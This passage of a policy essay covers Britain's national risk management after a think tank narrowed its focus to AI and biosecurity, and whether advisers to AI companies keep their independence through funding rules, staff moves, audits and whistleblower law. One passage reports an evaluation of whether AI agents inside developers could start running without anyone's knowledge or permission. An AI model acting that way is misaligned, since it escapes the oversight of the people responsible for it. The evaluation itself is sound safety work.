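| Longer horizon | Five years instead of two for non-malicious risks, plus a separate analysis of 26 slow-moving "chronic" risks |
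| Clear ownership | A lead department for each risk, with the Cabinet Office sharing the lead on those that affect the whole country |
| Chief risk officer | Not adopted, though the government appointed its first head of resilience in 2023 |
| Independent institute | Rejected in favour of temporary expert panels |
| Red teams (people whose job is to find flaws in a plan) | First used in the 2026 review of national capabilities |
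| Several scenarios for each risk | Under review, with changes due from 2027 |

The panels have some independence. The UK Government (2025) promised that someone from outside government would chair each one, and that it would publish their conclusions unless they had to stay secret. But the Cabinet Office convenes the panels, and they will examine its plans. The endowed institute that *Future Proof* proposed could choose its own subjects and keep studying one even if the government disliked it.

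The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was pleased with some of this progress. In its *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023), it said that several new commitments largely reflected its recommendations. It was less satisfied with the five-year horizon. CLTR argued in its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* that this was too short for some catastrophic risks, and asked for 15 to 25 years.

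It is hard to say how much of this was CLTR's doing, even for the longer horizon, which Founders Pledge counts among CLTR's achievements. The Royal Academy of Engineering had also reviewed the risk assessment, and its findings fed into the 2023 version, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023). A debate transcript from Parallel Parliament (2023) shows that a House of Lords committee also recommended a chief risk officer. The Covid-19 Inquiry, which had far more authority than any think tank, later pressed for red teams and an independent body.

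### The case for general capacity

The argument for keeping this work has three premises:

1. The next catastrophe may not be the one that advisers expect.
2. The same machinery serves many risks.
3. An AI crisis would itself involve emergency planning, infrastructure and public health.

If all three are true, even someone who cares only about AI has a reason to improve how the government handles disasters in general.

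Covid-19 supports the first premise, but awkwardly, because Britain had expected a pandemic. It had a plan for one, but had based its worst case on influenza. According to its public register, other emerging diseases could cause "up to 100 fatalities", and its influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown. Covid-19 killed tens of thousands of people in Britain, and *Future Proof* estimates that it cost the government more than £300 billion in 2020 alone.

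Using several scenarios might have helped, since one could have been a pandemic that wasn't influenza. A red team told to attack the plan might also have helped. Someone could have proposed these general reforms without knowing anything about coronaviruses.

But Britain already had a general system for managing risks, and it failed even though Ord and colleagues thought it identified risks reasonably well by international standards. They also noted that the figure of 100 deaths was out of line with academic evidence at the time, so a biosecurity adviser with good contacts might have corrected it as easily as a chief risk officer would have. Covid-19 is good evidence that a government needs both general and specialist knowledge of risk, but it is little help in deciding which of the two a small think tank should supply.

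The second premise is true of some risk management systems. The UK Government plans for "common consequences", such as the loss of water or electricity, because many different disasters lead to them. Water tankers are equally useful after a flood, a burst main or a cyberattack.

Longtermists can object that such preparations matter least for existential risks, which worry them most. Nobody recovers from extinction, so work on these risks is useful only if it prevents the catastrophe or stops a smaller disaster from growing into one. A stockpile does little to prevent the release of a dangerous AI model. This is a serious objection to general work on emergency response, but a weaker one to general work on risk ownership, because a minister who has to answer for a danger has a reason to prevent it.

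Britain's treatment of AI supports the third premise. In February 2026, an MP or peer asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the 2025 register already mentioned AI's challenges as a chronic risk. The government's guide to the July edition still classes AI as a chronic risk and mentions that it makes cyberattacks faster and easier, but does not list loss of control among the new risks.

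Officials score sudden emergencies from 1 to 5 and plan against a specific scenario, but they assess chronic risks by a separate method. AI advisers who want ministers to rehearse a loss of control of AI need a risk management specialist's knowledge of how a danger moves from one category to the other.

AI specialists can learn this, though. In September 2025, CLTR published a report on Britain's readiness for AI security incidents. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the report found that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in a crisis. CLTR did this emergency planning work shortly before it narrowed its mission, and an organisation that stops working on general risk management can still plan for AI emergencies.

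### The case for narrowing

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. AI and biological risks are larger and more urgent than the others.
2. Specialists are more useful to officials than generalists.
3. A small team has to choose.
4. General reform is slow.

Ord's estimates support the first premise. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These are one person's rough judgements, and the case for focusing on AI is as sensitive to them as the 2022 ranking of institutions was.

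His table also supports general work. He gave "unforeseen" human-made risks a 1 in 30 chance, the same as engineered pandemics, and gave a group of other human-made risks 1 in 50. Together, these unforeseen and other risks make up 28 percent of the sum of all his figures, while AI and engineered pandemics make up about 70 percent. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together make up less than 2 percent.

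So someone who accepts Ord's figures has good reason to stop working on nuclear war, but not to ignore dangers nobody has identified. A fair reply is that nobody knows how to prepare for unforeseen risks, and that some of them may involve AI anyway.

In 2021, *Future Proof* concentrated on AI and biosecurity partly because policymakers neglected them. AI now has its own Cabinet committee. AI risk may still get too little attention for its size, but the original argument from neglect is now weaker.

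The second premise is most plausible from a minister's point of view. A minister deciding whether to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA wants someone who understands DNA synthesis rather than someone with views on how to lay out a risk register. According to Founders Pledge, CLTR's expertise contributed to the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy and the 2023 biosecurity strategy. Specialist work is also easier to show to funders, because advisers can point to these documents.

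But risk management is also a specialism. James Ginns, who led CLTR's programme, brought experience of it from the airline business. Britain's AI Security Institute now employs many AI experts, so the government may gain more from someone like Ginns than from another AI expert.

Small teams do face a choice. CLTR had nine people when Founders Pledge described it, or three per area if split equally. A team of three loses a lot when one person leaves. But general work doesn't have to take many people. *Future Proof* names only one contributor to its section on risk management, Sam Hilton, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

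The fourth premise has the best evidence. In March 2023, Ginns told a parliamentary committee that the chief risk officer and the independent institute had "not happened", according to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023). Neither has happened since. In its Resilience Framework, first published in December 2022, the UK Government (2023) described a new method that would include several scenarios for each risk, and said it had already updated the assessment. In July 2026 it was still reviewing how to consider several scenarios, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

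This will discourage anyone who expects the crucial decisions about AI to come soon. But reform speeds up after a disaster or when the government reopens a question, and it has just reopened two. The review of the risk assessment will lead to changes from 2027, and the Cabinet Office has asked for views before it reviews the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergencies. So 2026 would be a bad time for an adviser who has spent five years asking for these changes to stop.

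The government has a strong financial reason to improve its risk management in general. If a disaster as expensive as Covid-19 comes once a century, it costs about £3 billion a year on average. Spending £8.3 million a year on better risk management would pay for itself if it reduced that cost by 0.3 percent. But a think tank is short of staff time, so it has to decide whether a month spent arguing for a chief risk officer, whom the government has refused for five years to appoint, would be better spent on AI.

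### An AI-assisted cyberattack

Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into the system that pays welfare benefits, and payments stop for two weeks. This is close to November's attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and the latest National Risk Register has new scenarios for attacks on water, police systems and data infrastructure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported.

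An AI team could help most before the attack, by warning officials how quickly models were getting better at hacking and pressing developers to restrict the most capable ones. During the attack, it might know whom to call at the company whose model the criminals were using. If CLTR is right that ministers lack the power to make a company act, an AI team is also the most likely to have noticed this and drafted a remedy.

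The general team would have asked how people would buy food. It might have persuaded the department to keep an offline copy of the payment list, agree with banks on emergency payments and rehearse the whole plan. These steps would help however the criminals got in, and would help just as much after an ordinary software failure, like the global IT outage of July 2024.

The AI team therefore makes this kind of attack less likely, and the general team makes it less harmful. Which team does more good depends on whether anyone can prevent the attack. If several developers sell models that can hack well, or if criminals can download one, a single company's restrictions achieve little and the backup plan becomes more valuable.

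### A nuclear crisis without AI

The register also covers a limited nuclear war between two foreign countries, which starts when one wrongly believes that the other is about to attack. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, a page from an earlier edition, describes famine in the region, a dramatic rise in the price of basic foods in Britain and possibly high levels of migration.

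An AI team has almost nothing to offer here. A biosecurity team might help hospitals and ports prepare for disease among refugees. Neither team is likely to have studied food, which is the problem that would affect most British households.

A general adviser reading that page might notice that the response it lists leaves out food supplies in Britain, although expensive food is one of the main predicted effects at home. The response consists of humanitarian aid, staff who can measure radiation, and border officials who would prepare for more refugees. The government may have a classified plan for food, or the food ministry may cover it under another risk. But someone has to ask whether such a plan exists, and specialists in nuclear weapons, who mostly try to prevent a war, may not think to.

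Supporters of narrowing can accept all of this and still not change their minds. Britain survives this scenario, with high prices and a difficult few years, so they might say that a charity worried about human extinction should leave it to the food ministry. That position is consistent, but it could leave Britain worse prepared for a disaster that would hurt millions of people without threatening civilisation. A general team might not have prevented that either, because with two or three people and 87 risks to consider, it might never have reached this one.

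### Who still does the general work

The government does most of this work. In 2025 the Cabinet Office merged its long-term resilience staff with its crisis unit to form the COBR Directorate, named after the government's emergency committee. This reversed a 2022 decision to keep the two apart, which Ginns had welcomed because the long term had been neglected. In the year after July 2025, the merged directorate helped respond to storms, terrorist attacks, a hantavirus outbreak and war in the Middle East. It may do both jobs well, but an outside adviser would be useful for checking that emergencies weren't taking up time meant for planning.

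Several outside organisations still work on government risk management. The National Preparedness Commission made 117 recommendations in an earlier review of the Civil Contingencies Act, according to Civil Service World's *A strong foundation for national resilience*. The commission also asked the consultancy PwC to report on how businesses can keep going in a crisis. The Tony Blair Institute says in *Forewarned Is Forearmed* that it has helped governments carry out national risk assessments, some for the first time. The Royal Academy of Engineering is working with the Cabinet Office on a different way to assess risk, which starts from what the country can cope with. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk still sends evidence to Parliament.

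General bodies are also taking up AI, so advice on AI emergencies doesn't come only from narrow organisations. The Government Office for Science has produced five AI scenarios for testing policies, according to *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026). In December, the Institute for Government, which studies how to make government more effective, published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026).

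CLTR's change will probably do little harm to ordinary resilience, because many others still push for better preparation for floods and power cuts, and these happen often enough to keep ministers' attention. The more likely loss is pressure to make the government's general risk management cover extreme risks. CLTR wanted the government to look up to 25 years ahead, perhaps keep a separate register for catastrophic risks, and find a way to include disasters that the reasonable worst case leaves out. A body that mainly wants better plans for storms has little reason to press for any of these changes.

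Nobody can currently measure this gap well. Counting reports or staff would show how much work people do, but not whether it makes anyone safer. The government's review of its capabilities is internal. PwC's *Connecting for continuity in crisis* calls for a baseline assessment of how prepared the country is for the threats in the register. Without one, nobody can tell whether preparedness falls after an adviser leaves. Even with a baseline, it would be hard to separate the effect of CLTR's absence from the effects of everything else that changed.

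Researchers could run a narrower test when the new assessment method arrives in 2027. They could check whether it looks further ahead or covers the extremes that the current method excludes, and whether anyone asked for these changes during the review. If nobody asked, the loss would be fairly clear. If others asked and the government refused, CLTR's help might not have made a difference.

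## Whether advisers to AI companies can stay independent

In 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told a parliamentary committee that the government had not adopted two of the Centre's main proposals, and it continued to advise the government afterwards. Public criticism may be riskier for someone who advises an AI company. The company may be the only source of the information the adviser needs, and a contract may limit what the adviser can say about it.

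An adviser is independent if it can reach an unwelcome conclusion, and say so, without losing something it can't afford to lose. Four questions help to judge this:

- Who pays the adviser?
- Who controls access to the information the adviser needs?
- Who decides what the adviser may publish?
- Where do the adviser's staff hope to work next?

Payment threatens an adviser's independence more when it comes from a company than from a government, because the company can profit from a favourable answer. An official may also want a flattering study, but does not profit from it personally. Some think tanks guard against both kinds of influence. For example, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) accepts no primary funding from governments or corporations, according to CFG's *Our funding*.

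Critics of a ministry can use official statistics, parliamentary inquiries and freedom of information requests, whereas hardly anyone can study an unreleased AI model without its developer's permission. But a ministry can also stop inviting a critic to briefings, and that critic cannot take the same advice to a rival, as a critic of an AI company could.

Ministries can be stricter than companies about publication. Leaking classified information can be a crime, whereas breaking a confidentiality agreement usually leads to a lawsuit. But ministers, unlike managers of a private company, have to answer questions in parliament.

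The prospect of a job probably influences advisers more when they advise a company than when they advise a government. GovAI's *Research Fellow* lists a salary of £84,000 to £103,500 for researchers in London. Frontier developers can usually pay much more, often partly in shares.

### The OpenAI grant

When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, the adviser paid the company. Open Philanthropy (2017) planned to pay the money over three years and expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the funding. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week and oversee safety and governance work with another director.

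Open Philanthropy therefore did well on payment and access, but less well on publication, because OpenAI's staff reviewed the page explaining the grant before Open Philanthropy published it.

The people involved also had close ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had identified OpenAI as one of the two most suitable organisations to work with, largely on its technical advisers' views. Disclosing these ties let readers allow for them, but did not remove them. (The judgement itself was sound, because OpenAI did become extremely important.)

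Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders still can't easily answer that. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter was unsure what anyone could legally share, and added that it is hard to establish how much difference a director made. A board seat gives an adviser excellent access, but its duties make it harder to tell the public what that access achieved.

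### Staff who move

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI and later left to lead long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. For a time he also chaired GovAI's advisory board. As a safeguard, GovAI's *Conflict of interest* requires people with a moderate or strong conflict to stay out of the decision concerned. Those with a strong conflict must also keep their opinions on the decision to themselves.

These rules work well for a single decision, such as whether to publish a paper criticising DeepMind, but less well for someone who helps set an organisation's direction, because nearly everything GovAI studies could affect DeepMind. This particular conflict seems to be over. GovAI's latest annual report lists five board members, who don't include Dafoe or anyone GovAI describes as working for an AI developer.

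Many other people have moved from GovAI to AI companies. GovAI intends some of this, since part of its mission is to supply institutions with people who understand AI. In 2025, it hosted 81 people on three-month fellowships. Some went on to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and others to think tanks and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers leaving its one-year programme joined AISI, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. GovAI also lends staff to governments, so ministries have a similar problem.

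People move between the other organisations too. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and joined Anthropic in 2025. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic that November. He showed his post about the move to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. Miles Brundage went in the other direction, from leading policy research at OpenAI to running AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

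Staff moves between AI companies and outside organizations can do good. Someone who has worked at a developer knows which of its safety claims deserve suspicion, and someone from a think tank may raise concerns that a company's managers would otherwise ignore. But a young researcher who hopes for a job at DeepMind has a reason to soften their criticism of it.

There is no documented case of GovAI changing a finding for this reason. In the year that it advised companies on their safety frameworks, it criticised their plans to weaken safeguards when competitors release similar models. Self-censorship would be hard to detect, however, because it mostly consists of not writing certain papers. A long ban on joining AI companies would defeat much of the purpose of GovAI's training. A narrower rule, that nobody may join a company within a year of assessing it, would interfere less with that purpose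 and deal with the worst cases.

### Rules about money

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before. It names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy among its donors. Its policy is to take no donations from for-profit organisations, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has a similar rule.

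METR goes further by taking no money from AI companies and refusing donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. The second rule could cost it large donations, because some of these employees own valuable shares in their companies. METR does accept large amounts of free computing from developers, in the form of tokens for using their models. It also gets money from AISI and the European AI Office, which could make it harder to criticise them.

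The Partnership on AI, which technology companies helped to found, accepts corporate money. Its *Transparency and Governance* explains that the organization's main corporate funding is always for general support, so that donors don't gain undue influence over its agenda. This should stop a company from paying for a particular report, but a company that dislikes several reports can still leave the Partnership.

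| Organisation | Money from companies | What could still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Refuses donations from for-profit organisations | A few large philanthropic funders, and staff who may want jobs at developers |
| METR | Refuses AI companies' money and donations from frontier developers' employees | Access to models and free use of them |
| IAPS | Refuses money from for-profit organisations | Philanthropic funders |
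| Partnership on AI | Accepts it, mainly for general support | Corporate donors who could leave |
| CFG | Refuses it as primary funding | Foundations and public grants |

Rules that distinguish for-profit from nonprofit donors can miss nonprofits with a financial stake in an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but much of its wealth, roughly $130 billion on paper, is its stake in OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. A think tank could take a grant from the foundation and still truthfully say that it accepts no money from for-profit organisations.

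GovAI and IAPS also refuse money that they believe might compromise their independence, so they could turn down a grant from a foundation whose wealth is mostly shares in an AI developer. But they would have to make that judgement with a large sum on offer, unless they decide now whether to accept money from any such foundation.

### The case for working closely with developers

The argument has three premises:

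1. Developers hold the information that advisers need.
2. Companies can change their decisions faster than governments can.
3. Cheap safety measures can spread from one company to others.

Karnofsky argued much of this in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. He pointed out that he has a conflict of interest because he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

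The first premise is mostly true for now. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR used this access to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly do so on a small scale but could not make such an operation hard to stop. No outsider could have done this work without the companies' help.

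Laws may make advisers less dependent on companies' goodwill. From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance, according to MINT Research. Technical methods can also help. In a pilot evaluation described by MINT Research, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it could not prepare its model for them.

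On speed, Karnofsky compared AI safety with Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners it funded asked grocers and fast food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. He told Wiblin that ten protesters could be enough to get a promise, whereas people fight over every line of a law. But a company can abandon a promise quickly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unconditional commitment on dangerous models. Karnofsky thought companies had kept about half of their egg promises, perhaps more. If only half of such promises last, persuading a company is as worthwhile as passing an equally strong law that everyone obeys only if it is at least twice as easy.

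The comparison with eggs also supports the third premise, though it doesn't necessarily support close cooperation with companies. One company's promise made the next easier to obtain, but the campaigners were outsiders who had signed no confidentiality agreements with the company and could embarrass it in public. Karnofsky would probably reply that somebody first has to work out which safety measures are cheap and useful, and that inside knowledge helps with that. Outside campaigners could then press every company to adopt them.

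Measures that are easy to adopt also have limits. Karnofsky told Wiblin that the aim of this approach is to make the situation better, not good, and that he saw no way to reach a really low level of risk without government policy.

### The case for keeping a distance

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Advice can make a company look responsible without changing its decisions.
2. Critics who depend on a company's cooperation become gentler.
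3. Private companies have no public mandate to make choices that affect everyone.

The first is a danger even when an adviser is careful. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others was a set of informal pilots, without the formal access that METR thinks evaluators need. Presumably some people had mistaken those pilots for proper audits. A clear statement of limits helps, but more people will hear that a respected nonprofit tested the model than will read the statement.

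Advisers can reduce this problem by checking whether they ever change what the company does. If after two years an adviser cannot name, even privately to its own board, one decision that it changed, it should probably stop letting the company use its name.

METR's own account gives some support to the second premise. In the 2026 pilot, a company could leave at any point before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not announce the departure. A company could also have METR remove private information from the report, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said that its need for good relationships affected how hard it resisted these requests. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not especially relevant to its assessment.

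A careful researcher might leave out such claims anyway. The companies also had no right to approve the final report, though some earlier agreements had given them one, so METR became more independent while continuing to work with them. Letting a company leave without telling readers is harder to defend. If the company with the worst safeguards leaves, the report covers only companies with better ones, and readers can't tell that any company is missing. METR could fix this by naming every participant before the work starts.

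The third premise is true even when the advice is good. Voters can remove a minister who accepts an unreasonable risk at the next election, but they can't remove the managers of an AI company. An adviser who helps those managers choose well improves their decision without giving anyone else a say in it.

If advisers stayed away, the public would still have no say, because the managers would still make the decision, with less advice. The objection is strongest when voluntary arrangements persuade politicians that a law is unnecessary. Advisers can partly answer it by publicly supporting rules that would take the most important decisions away from their own clients, as Karnofsky did in general terms. If a company stops working with them because of this, it has shown that it did not want independent advice.

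### A broken promise and a confidentiality agreement

Suppose an adviser who has signed a confidentiality agreement with an AI company discovers that the company is not following its own safety policy. The policy requires a certain test before employees start using a new model, but they have been using one for a month without that test.

The adviser should first check the facts with the staff responsible, since there may be an innocent explanation. If there isn't, the adviser should tell the company's directors or, at OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee. A confidentiality agreement will usually allow this because the information stays inside the organisation. But the adviser may not be able to reach the directors without going through management, so this is worth settling in the contract.

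If the directors do nothing, publishing what happened would probably break the agreement. Some organisations' own rules would also forbid it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI developers on the basis of private information. A METR researcher may say publicly that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, because anyone can read the framework, but could not say that the company was ignoring the framework if they knew this only from private information.

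Such a rule is reasonable because companies would share much less with people who might repeat what they heard. But it means outsiders can criticise a company's promises more easily than its conduct.

The adviser may also decide that staying silent does more good. In an invented example, access lets the adviser change one major decision in ten, and the company will make 12 equally important decisions over the next three years. By staying silent, the adviser can expect to change 1.2 of them. Speaking out would end the access and has a 50 percent chance of correcting this breach, which amounts to an expected 0.5 decisions corrected.

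Staying silent looks better by this calculation, and it will look better next time for the same reason. Managers can work this out, and once they know that the adviser will never speak out, they have less reason to listen. If the adviser's chance of changing each decision fell below about one in 24, speaking out would be better by the same calculation. It is therefore safer for advisers to decide before starting work which discoveries they would have to speak out about.

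### What the law protects

American law gives this adviser little reliable protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Most protections for private workers cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws, apart from New York's, protect only people who report illegal conduct, and many AI dangers are not illegal.

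California's SB 53 protects warnings about AI only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The law protects employees, so it may not protect an outside adviser.

Legal protection for people who report a company also depends on which policy the company broke. Breaking a framework that SB 53 covers is illegal, so reporting it is more likely to count as reporting illegal conduct. Someone who reports a breach of a voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, may have to show that the breach also created a serious danger or broke a law. People may therefore have the least protection when they report breaches of the promises that go furthest beyond the law.

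Securities law may offer another route, because a company that misleads investors about whether it follows a safety policy could be breaking the law. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators also acted against the methods companies used to buy employees' silence, as Sayidali and colleagues describe.

In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked workers with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal AI development to report it, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly. But anonymity may not help our adviser much if only three outsiders knew about the missing test.

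Congress is considering broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody had broken a law. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, people could take their warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and anyone whose company retaliated could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and another senator proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, which would also cover contractors.

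Another proposal, a draft House bill, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Depending on its final wording, the bill could weaken state protections, including parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Employees face pressures that these laws only partly address. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In June that year, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained publicly that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

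Company policies can help too, but internal reporting channels like Anthropic's are mainly for employees. The usual legal remedies, such as reinstatement, are also mainly for employees. An outside adviser has no job at the company to return to, and a court is unlikely to order the company to keep asking for advice.

The adviser's contract therefore matters at least as much as whistleblower law. It could give the adviser direct access to the board and permission to report a serious breach to a regulator. It could also let the adviser announce that the work had ended early, without giving the reason. The public would then know that an outside adviser had left, and the company's confidential information would stay protected.
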